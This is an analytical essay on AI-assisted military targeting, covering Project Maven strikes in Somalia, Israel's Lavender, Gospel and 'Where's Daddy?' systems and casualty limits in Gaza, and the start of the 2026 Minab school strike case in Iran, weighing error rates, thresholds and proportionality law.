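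The higher average could be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means 9 of the 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of the 153, a difference at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The records are also uncertain. The new analysis includes at least 104 deaths across the two periods, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier summary, gives a minimum of 91 for declared or likely US actions since 2007, so the new analysis probably includes less certain strikes or newly recorded cases. If the share of weakly sourced reports differed between the two periods, the comparison would be skewed.

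US Africa Command's figures were far lower. By early 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 strike, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. It had first announced that the strike killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The command had interviewed no witnesses in Somalia. It said this was partly because it could not reach areas held by the armed group al-Shabaab, and that it could assess allegations by several other methods. Without witness interviews, it was poorly placed to rule out Airwars' higher count.

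### Looser rules and new software

The rules for strikes had also changed. Until 2017, US forces in Somalia needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed this standard there. The White House would not confirm the designation. But Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the "burden of proof" for whom US forces could attack, and why, had "changed dramatically". He said the change led to strikes that US forces would not previously have carried out.

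Near certainty limits the acceptable doubt about civilian harm, whereas a casualty cut-off value limits the expected number of deaths. Removing the near-certainty requirement would allow more strikes, and a larger share of them would probably harm civilians. Airwars' figures fit that pattern, but software that found more targets and misled some operators could also produce it.

The dates offer a partial way to separate the two explanations:

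| Period | Near-certainty standard | Maven in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to March 2017 | In force | No |
| March to December 2017 | Reportedly removed in parts of the country | No |
| December 2017 to December 2019 | Reportedly removed in parts of the country | Yes, though operators disconnected it at first |

Shabibi's "before" period combines the first two rows. Comparing the second row with the third would keep the near-certainty rule roughly constant, but nine months may include too few strikes for a firm answer. The Trump administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, which would also complicate this comparison.

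The looser rules probably explain more of the increase than Maven does, at least in the early months. Bolduc directly attributes additional strikes to the looser rules, while the best evidence about Maven's first use is that the operators unplugged it. Shabibi's narrower conclusion still holds, because these figures show no sign that AI reduced civilian harm. The Intercept article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

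### The records that could settle it

To separate the causes, investigators would need several classified facts about each strike:

- whether Maven was running, what it detected and with what confidence score
- whether a person had already found the target without it
- which rules applied, who approved the strike and how long they took
- the casualty estimate and the evidence for positive identification
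- who died, according to an investigation that did not rely only on the original video

Investigators could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same area and under the same rules. The programme reached more than 60 sites in 2018, so there may be enough variation for a useful comparison. Investigators would also need records of strikes that commanders called off, because a list of completed strikes would omit cases where Maven detected a civilian, such as a shepherd, and the operator held fire.

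Some of these records may not exist. Jessica Dorsey, the law professor cited earlier for her objections to numerical limits, told The Independent that Central Command's answer about al-Rawi implies the command cannot trace the intelligence behind a target. By March 2026 Whitworth's agency had a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI, but the disclosure would help investigators only if it stayed in the strike file.

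Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The figure of 104 is the command's own count for 2026 up to the beginning of December.

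## Lavender and the selection of human targets in Gaza

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. The Israeli military then decided that it could bomb any member of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad at home, whatever his rank and even with civilians present. In earlier wars it had reserved such strikes for a few dozen senior commanders. Intelligence officers had researched each commander by hand to establish who he was, where he lived, how he communicated and when he was at home, but they could not do this for tens of thousands of people.

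Software called Lavender filled the gap, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Lavender ranks people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants, whereas Project Maven's models look for objects in images. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the article on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had used such systems during the war. He said in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024) that most of them talked to him because they knew his critical views and had criticisms of their own. That could bias their accounts, though two of the officers defended using the software.

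### From a score to a target

Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on people Israeli intelligence already regarded as militants, and it scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Sources told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

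The first two are weak evidence, especially in a war, when families flee and people lose or lend their phones. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

Someone has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system of this kind: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." It is not publicly known who set the threshold during the war, or at what score. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when a day's targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more.

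The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes similar pressure. The air force used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. B. said the total kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Officers could lower the cut-off score, or the military could define "operative" more broadly. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on rescue workers will give high scores to other people who communicate like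 them, so raising the cut-off would not reliably remove those people.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the military then let officers adopt the lists without researching each person, Abraham's sources said.

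If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Sampling error makes that figure somewhat uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, for instance, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

The larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas also ran ministries, a police force and rescue services, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as correct, the real share of civilians on the list was above 10 per cent.

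Pre-war estimates of Hamas's strength suggest that Lavender's list probably contained more than 3,700 people who were not fighters. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) puts the US and Israeli estimates at 25,000 to 30,000 members of the military wing. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 names on the list were correct, it contained 33,300 fighters. Even if Lavender had identified all 30,000 Hamas fighters in the higher estimate, the other 3,300 would have had to come from Islamic Jihad. That is possible, and the estimates may have been too low, but a classifier rarely identifies every member of a group.

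The same error would look much smaller as a false positive rate, as with the truck detector described earlier, because 3,700 is 0.16 per cent of the roughly 2.27 million people in Gaza who belonged to neither group's military wing.

### Lowering the cut-off

A lower cut-off makes the list longer and less accurate, because a useful score ranks the people most likely to be militants at the top. In the following table, the middle row uses the reported figures, except for its cut-off score. All the cut-off scores and the other two rows are invented.

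| Cut-off score | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong | Share of the newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25,000 | 1,300 | 5% | – |
| 80 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 20% |
| 70 | 47,000 | 10,700 | 23% | 70% |

On the days B. described, officers had run out of names above the old cut-off, so all the new targets came from the group just added. If they lowered the cut-off from 80 to 70, seven in ten of those targets would be wrong, but the officers might still be relying on a test that had found one in ten to be wrong.

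An accuracy test is therefore valid only for the cut-off it used. Abraham's sources mention one such test, early in the war, and say the cut-off changed with demand. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

### The 20-second check

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He only had to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the military wings have no women in their ranks. "I had zero added value as a human," he said. At that speed, 26 people could check all 37,000 names in one eight-hour shift.

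The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but miss one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. Officers still had to consider the expected civilian harm before a strike, but the limits allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

Other accounts describe more varied checks. Abraham told The New Yorker that the male-or-female check was the protocol only in certain parts of the military, and that some junior officers found it so outrageous that they checked further. The Washington Post reported that a Lavender prediction originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support it. The military cut this to one at the start of the war, and one soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked without any. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or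 the Gospel, a related system, took from three minutes to five hours. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in the military wing. Three others said that in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

Twenty seconds was therefore probably normal for some officers in the first weeks, but it can't be treated as an average for the whole campaign.

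B. defended the reliance on statistics by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about grieving soldiers who choose targets freely, but it doesn't justify skipping the research that might have shown a particular name was wrong.

Another officer argued that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time, and that the military should accept the margin of error for junior militants. This reverses the formula from Schmitt and Schauss discussed earlier, in which an attacker needs more certainty when the target is worth less. The junior militants, whom one officer called "garbage targets", received the least checking.

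### "Where's Daddy?" and the family home

The air force also had to know where a marked man was before it could bomb him. "Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

A phone signal alone gives only a rough position, which in a crowded street could fit hundreds of people and may be out of date within minutes. Kingsley describes a system that compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic speakers could then listen for the wanted man. The address identified the exact building, and a man who had come home for the night would probably stay long enough for a strike, but his family and neighbours would be there too.

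At first, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking programs, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had crossed into Israel on October 7. One source said that within weeks they were entering everyone Lavender had marked. Fairly junior officers could make these decisions. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

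A strike could miss its target even when the target had been correctly identified. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including "Where's Daddy?", and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Hours also often passed between the last assessment of a house and the strike, so the target could leave before the bomb fell. One of Abraham's sources had helped bomb a house with two families inside and later learned that the target had not been there.

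An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. Suppose the air force carries out 1,000 such strikes, each bomb kills everyone inside, and 10 per cent of the names are wrong:

- 900 strikes kill 900 militants and 9,000 civilians.
- 100 strikes kill 1,100 civilians and no militants.

If Lavender had produced a perfect list, it would have prevented the 1,100 deaths in the second group, in houses where there was no lawful target. The other 9,000 civilians would still have died, because the military chose to attack these men at home.

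UN figures cited by Abraham are consistent with a campaign of strikes on homes. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. The figures don't show how many of those families were at home with someone on Lavender's list, and strikes on tunnels and tower blocks also killed families.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. The Washington Post describes it as a layer on top of hundreds of smaller prediction programs, including Lavender, that search a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion,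 and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, the military's store of approved targets.

Fabric over freshly dug earth is fairly direct evidence of a military object. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation by Abraham for +972 Magazine, reported that the Gospel also recommended private homes where suspected militants lived. Such a recommendation can be no more reliable than the evidence that the resident is a militant.

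Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. The number of targets struck also rose:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (51 days) | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 (11 days) | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 429 |

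The totals include targets that officers found without the Gospel. In a November 2, 2023 press release, the military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

Intelligence officers told Abraham that the air force had run out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept striking for much longer, at more than three times the daily rate. Better software may explain part of this, but so does the decision to count the home of every junior militant as a target. Kochavi's figures count the targets produced but don't measure how many the system identified correctly.

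A source in the unit that produced targets said its staff believed they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Senior commanders had little chance to correct for this, because the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, a former official told The Washington Post.

### The Israeli military's account

The fullest official reply is a public explanation by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026. In it, the IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. In an earlier statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.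 It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

By this account, a suggestion from either tool only starts an inquiry. A trained analyst must independently examine the evidence and establish that the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding, and a separate operational commander, who receives legal and other professional advice, then decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and the rules forbid approving strikes by category. The military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

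The IDF also argue that the tools protect civilians. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters who hide among the population, and evidence about any one of them may be scattered across intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents. A database that combines these sources could show an analyst that a suspect left the group years ago, or that his phone now belongs to his cousin. An analyst working from a single file might miss both facts and approve the strike. Without such tools, the military would still fight the same war, but with slower and less complete research.

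This argument is sound as long as analysts use the time they save to check each target. Abraham's sources said the military used that time to produce more targets instead.

Much of the official account can be true even if the officers' account is too, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An order requiring independent verification doesn't show that anyone spent more than 20 seconds on it. The military could support its position by publishing how often analysts rejected names from Lavender. If the list was 10 per cent wrong and the checks worked, analysts should have rejected at least one name in ten.

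The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. The officers' version is more credible on this point because three people separately described the scores to The Washington Post, and a serving officer gave the 2023 lecture about ranking people and choosing a threshold.

### What others have confirmed

Nearly all the evidence about Lavender comes from anonymous people, since Israeli soldiers risk prison for describing such systems. Some of them may have spoken to more than one newspaper, so the later reports are not certain to be independent. They still support some of the original claims much better than others:

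| Claim in the 2024 investigation | Later support |
|---|---|
| Lavender gave people a likelihood score | Three people told The Washington Post the same |
| In some units, being on the list was enough | Three officers told Kingsley the same |
| Officers sometimes checked only that the target was male | One person told The Washington Post the same |
| Officers lowered the cut-off when targets ran short | Indirect: five officers described pressure to meet daily numbers |
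| Lavender marked 37,000 people | None, beyond Abraham's four sources |
| A sample showed 90 per cent accuracy | None |
| The check took 20 seconds | None; the shortest time in The Washington Post is three minutes |

The numbers are therefore the least certain part of the account. The loss of checks on the list is better established and matters more, because even a 5 per cent error rate would have put 1,850 people on the list by mistake.

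Sylvia (2025) notes that outsiders still cannot examine the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the Israeli military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found, using internal company data, that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the October 7 attack. That figure measures how much the military used the models, not how many targets came from them.

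Facial recognition adds another possible source of error. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute cites whistleblowers who said that Israeli biometric systems had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests. A wrongly arrested man can be released, but the Washington Post reported that soldiers also used facial recognition before strikes, to compare photos of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the men were still active members. A correct match confirms only a man's identity, so if the database is wrong about his role in Hamas, the match makes a mistaken strike more likely.

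## Israel's civilian casualty limits after October 7, 2023

On the afternoon of the Hamas attack, the Israeli military ordered that mid-ranking officers could approve strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024) gives the time of the order as 1 p.m. Officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine had already mentioned a limit of about that size, but Kingsley's New York Times investigation of December 26, 2024 revealed the order. Kingsley's team drew on dozens of military documents and on interviews with over 100 people, mostly soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped choose or vet targets.

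### From zero to twenty

In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could usually order an air strike only if they expected no civilian casualties, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, and on rare occasions ten. They attacked ordinary fighters only when the fighters were alone outdoors.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. But a source told +972 Magazine that commanders in previous operations had made exceptions, permitting dozens of civilian deaths in an attack on a single senior official.

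The new order raised the civilian casualty limit and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on junior fighters at home. There were tens of thousands of these fighters, so the wider range of targets probably mattered at least as much as the higher limit.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave different figures. One said the limit for a junior militant was 20 civilians in the first weeks, and another said 15. B., a senior officer, remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. None of the others mentioned the drop to five. The Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence, citing testimonies from soldiers, told The Washington Post that the figure was about 15. Headquarters may have set their own limits below the general ceiling of 20, or some of the officers may have misremembered.

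According to B., a low limit stopped strikes. When the limit was five, he said, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". But in the first days, he said, the officers "didn't really count people" in the houses they bombed, and a limit of 15 has no effect if nobody estimates how many civilians a strike would kill.

### Hundreds for a senior commander

The military accepted far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a summary of Kingsley's findings, says the high command approved a few strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. Israel Hayom's summary says more than 100.

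+972 Magazine's sources named two such strikes. On December 2, 2023, the air force tried to kill Wisam Farhat, the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion, and B. said the officers knew that more than 100 civilians would die. On October 17, it bombed part of the Bureij refugee camp to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal. A source said the military had authorised about 300 civilian deaths, ten times the cut-off value reported for Osama bin Laden. A resident recalled that rescuers pulled out about 50 bodies on the first day and kept digging for another four days, so the final toll is unclear.

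One officer described a scale with a limit for a battalion commander, a higher one for a brigade commander, and so on. Such a scale is closer to the proportionality rule than a single limit is, since it allows more civilian harm for a larger military advantage. But rank is a rough measure of advantage. Killing a battalion commander may disrupt hundreds of fighters during a battle but achieve little if the battalion has already collapsed.

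### The daily limit

On October 8 the military also set a daily limit, under which strikes on military targets could "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", according to a Times passage quoted by the US news site Common Dreams.

Summaries of the investigation differ on what happened to this limit. Common Dreams describes the October 8 order as removing an earlier limit. Reuters reports that the military removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day, but gives no date. Reuters' version fits the order's quoted wording better, because permitting "up to 500" sets a limit. The military most likely introduced the daily limit on October 8 and later dropped it.

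While it lasted, the daily limit would have allowed 25 strikes at 20 civilians each. The military hit an average of 429 targets a day in the first five weeks. At that rate, it could have stayed within the limit only if its estimates averaged no more than about 1.2 civilians per target. That is possible, since many targets were tunnels or empty buildings, and underestimates would also have lowered the total.

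Without a daily limit, there was no reported ceiling on total civilian deaths. Twenty civilians for each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked would come to 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody has suggested that the military planned for that many deaths, but the limit on each strike would not have prevented them.

### Estimating who was at home

In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house, and recorded the expected civilian deaths in a target file. After October 7 they largely replaced this work with software, +972 Magazine reported. The calculation was:

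estimated occupants = residents before the war × share of the area's population still there

The software estimated how many people lived in a building before the war from its size and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left, which could produce fractions of a person. If half seemed to have left, it counted a house of ten people as five.

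The military estimated the share of residents still in an area mainly from mobile phone data. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a military map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by the share of its residents who had left, based on the locations of more than a million phones. Human Rights Watch also found what looked like data from this system in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The population figures matched census data that were ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them.

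A soldier described a similar method to The Washington Post. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, took that as the number of people in the district, and divided it by the number thought to live there. If the occupancy rate was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. This rate is not a casualty estimate, because a quarter of the residents is three people in a house of 12 but 30 in an apartment tower of 120.

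The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and people whose phones were switched off or out of power. Before the war Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people, or 45 for every 100. If the software counted each phone as one person, a full district would appear 45 per cent occupied, and a district where 55 per cent of the people remained would get a green light. Comparing the number of phones with the pre-war number would remove this error. It would still miss people whose phones were out of power, and Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza.

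An accurate count of the people left in a district can still produce a badly wrong estimate for a single house. Suppose a district has 100 houses, each home to a family of ten, and 80 families leave. The software correctly calculates that 20 per cent of the people remain and assigns two to each house, but 80 houses are empty and 20 still hold ten people each. These errors would cancel out over many strikes if the air force chose houses at random. But it was looking for houses to which a wanted man had just returned, and a house with one resident at home is more likely to have the others at home too. In this example, the estimate for such a house would be two when the real number would often be close to ten. The error would be smaller if men often stayed behind alone.

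Displacement made it even harder to know who was in a house. One of +972 Magazine's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it together. He said the military knew the model made such errors and used it because it was faster. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times in October 2023 that the phone-tracking system was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed. His defence may hold for deciding whether a district is ready for a ground advance, but it is much weaker for judging who is in a particular house.

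### The same limit, a larger building

As with the US formula, a lower casualty estimate can loosen a limit even if the limit's number stays the same. The table shows the largest building, by pre-war residents, that would fall within the limit if everyone thought to be inside counts toward it.

| Share of residents assumed to have left | Limit of 20 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 residents | 10 residents |
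| 50 per cent | 40 | 20 |
| 75 per cent | 80 | 40 |
| 80 per cent | 100 | 50 |

With a limit of 20 civilians, an officer who believes that 80 per cent of an area's residents have left can approve a strike on a building that used to house 100 people. If only half of the building's residents have left, the strike endangers 50 people.

From November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets, according to Reuters, though the rules remained far looser than before the war. Halving the limit from 20 to 10 would also halve the number of residents a building could have and still be attacked, as long as the assumed evacuation rate stayed the same. If that rate rose from zero to 80 per cent, the limit of 10 would allow an attack on a building with 50 residents, up from 20 under the old limit.

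In 2025, the Israeli military may have underestimated how many civilians were in the places it bombed. After Israel resumed the war in March, the military marked neighbourhoods "green" when it calculated that no more than 20 per cent of the population remained, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). A house that had held ten people then counted as holding two. Two intelligence sources said that in May the military was killing families in homes it recorded as empty or nearly empty. One said he had seen Khan Younis marked green when it clearly hadn't emptied. In a school bombed around that time, three times as many civilians died as the military had estimated were there.

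A strike in Khan Younis in May 2025 hit the home of the doctor Alaa al-Najjar, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The military said it had targeted "suspects" and that the area had been evacuated. The estimate for the house is not public, so it is uncertain whether the model or some other failure was responsible.

The soldier who described the traffic-light program said that calling residents to ask whether they were home would have been slower but more accurate. Staff would need to check the house itself for a casualty limit to work in these conditions, or assume that everyone was still there until they had evidence that people had left.

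### Weapons, warnings and reviews

The higher limit also made it easier to choose a more destructive weapon. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force used only unguided bombs to kill junior militants, to save expensive ones. The officer called C. said this usually meant destroying the whole house. The air force reserved more precise "floor bombs", which could hit one storey of a tall building, for more important targets. Saving munitions can be a legitimate military concern, especially with a second war possible in Lebanon, but the duty of precaution requires an attacker to use the less harmful weapon where feasible, even if the expected civilian deaths from each weapon are below the limit.

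Kingsley's team found that the military also made less use of "roof knocks", very small bombs dropped on a roof to warn residents that a larger one is coming (The National, *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings*, 2024). International law requires an effective warning where circumstances permit, but, as The Jerusalem Post points out, it does not require roof knocks. A warning often defeats the purpose of an attack when the target is a person. *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, gives an example from Kingsley's article. A senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an attack in 2014 after warnings meant for civilians. In 2023 the air force bombed without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

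In earlier strikes on individuals, intelligence staff checked afterward whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. +972 Magazine's sources said the military dropped this check for junior militants to save time. For those strikes, staff learned from the air force only whether the building had been destroyed. Kingsley's team found that the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes or to punish officers for wrongdoing.

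The missing reviews made the occupancy model more dangerous because its errors could go uncorrected from 2023 to 2025. Checking even a few dozen strikes could have shown that houses marked as holding two people often held ten, and staff could then have corrected the formula.

### What the death counts show

Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere, according to Kingsley. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* compares that month in Gaza with the deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded, March 2017 in Iraq, when US-led forces were fighting for Mosul. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

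| | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, October 7–31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed, minimum | 1,470 | 5,139 |
| Incidents with at least 10 civilian deaths | 46 | 195 |
| Incidents with at least 20 civilian deaths | 26 | 65 |
| Incidents with 10 to 19 civilian deaths | 20 | 130 |

Incidents with at least 20 deaths were two and a half times as common in Gaza, but those with 10 to 19 deaths were six and a half times as common. We would expect this pattern if officers were using a new authority to risk up to 20 civilians, but it does not prove that they were, because strikes on family homes tend to kill about that many people whatever the limit. Airwars found that when civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members were killed. The limit made such strikes permissible, but the decision to attack men at home explains the number of deaths equally well.

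The 65 larger incidents killed 33 civilians on average. Senior commanders may have approved some of them, and in others planners may have expected fewer deaths. Telling these cases apart would require the strike files. The largest incidents include the October 31 bombing of Jabalia refugee camp, where Airwars recorded at least 126 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters killed.

Airwars's figures suggest that a smaller share of deadly incidents killed ten or more people in Gaza than in Mosul, although Airwars says the share was larger. It counts 85 deadly incidents in the Mosul month, so the 46 that killed ten or more would be more than half, compared with fewer than four in ten in Gaza. The two Mosul figures may follow different rules about disputed cases, so the number of large incidents is better evidence than their share. The Gaza number will probably rise, since Airwars had about 200 more incidents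 from those weeks to publish.

Death counts can't show whether tightening the limits in November worked. Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, according to Israel Hayom. Deaths would have fallen with the rate of fire even if the limits had stayed the same.

### The military's reply

In a statement to the Times, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7 but said its forces had fought lawfully throughout. It called the conflict unprecedented and argued that the conditions affected the choice of targets and which precautions were feasible. A senior officer told the newspaper that military leaders changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat.

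The Algemeiner's *Legally Blind* (2025), an opinion article, complains that the Times accused Israel of undermining its safeguards while acknowledging that Israel had complied with the law of armed conflict. Both claims can be true, because a limit of zero was stricter than the law and Israel could loosen it considerably without necessarily breaking the law. It is harder to determine whether a limit of 20 for a junior fighter was still lawful.

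The existential threat matters less to this question than the officer's remark suggests, because proportionality compares the harm from an attack with the advantage expected from that attack. A larger threat can make it more valuable to destroy a particular rocket launcher or command post, but it doesn't make every junior fighter equally valuable as a target.

### Can one number cover a class of targets?

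The strongest legal objection is that, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the military applied the limit to all suspected junior militants without weighing the advantage of killing each one against the expected harm. An officer called A. said the military's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. He said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* summarises similar testimony to The Guardian about "pre-authorised allowances" for certain categories of target.

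The military denies this. It told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

A fixed number can be lawful if it only limits what an officer may approve alone, as the US cut-off value did. The officer must still decide whether 12 deaths would be excessive for the particular man targeted, and refuse the strike if they would be. The 1 p.m. order, as the newspapers describe it, could be a limit of this kind. But if A. is right, officers treated an estimate below the limit as sufficient for approval, and nobody judged whether the expected deaths were excessive, as the law requires.

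Legal advisers could in theory make that judgement once for a whole class, but they would have to set the number low enough for its least important member. "Junior militant" covers both a man who fires anti-tank missiles every day and a man who appears on a list but has done nothing for a year. Twenty civilian deaths would be very hard to justify for the first and impossible for the second. In 2025, +972 Magazine's sources said most of the people targeted since March were low-level, and some had no rank.

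The treaty's requirement of a "concrete and direct" advantage makes it difficult to defend the limit on the grounds that each junior fighter's death contributes to the defeat of Hamas, which is worth a great deal. That argument also requires weighing the benefit of the whole campaign against the harm of a single strike. If the relevant advantage is killing 10,000 junior fighters, it should be weighed against the civilians killed in all 10,000 strikes.

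The occupancy model raises a separate legal problem. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told +972 Magazine that relying on imprecise statistical data to estimate civilian harm could violate the duty of precaution. A commander who knows that the model regularly reports full houses as nearly empty, and has time to check, can't reasonably rely on its estimate, though an honest mistake about who was in a house may be excusable.

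In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza (United Nations, 2025). Israel called the report "false and fabricated" (Burke, 2025, *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission says*). Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so the finding does not settle whether a particular strike, or a casualty limit of 20, was proportionate.

The UN commission counted 60,199 Palestinians killed by the end of July 2025, 83 per cent of them civilians, or about five civilians for each fighter. *UN commission finds Israel committed genocide in Gaza* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) traces the 83 per cent figure to Israeli intelligence. The average is well below 20, but it could be that low even if thousands of strikes caused excessive harm, because strikes that killed only fighters bring it down.

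## The 2026 US air campaign in Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, to select targets. That morning at least one US missile apparently hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The American planners seem to have misidentified the building, whereas Israeli planners in Gaza often misjudged how many people were in a house.

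### From a detection to a strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the software at a Palantir conference in March. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describe these steps:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
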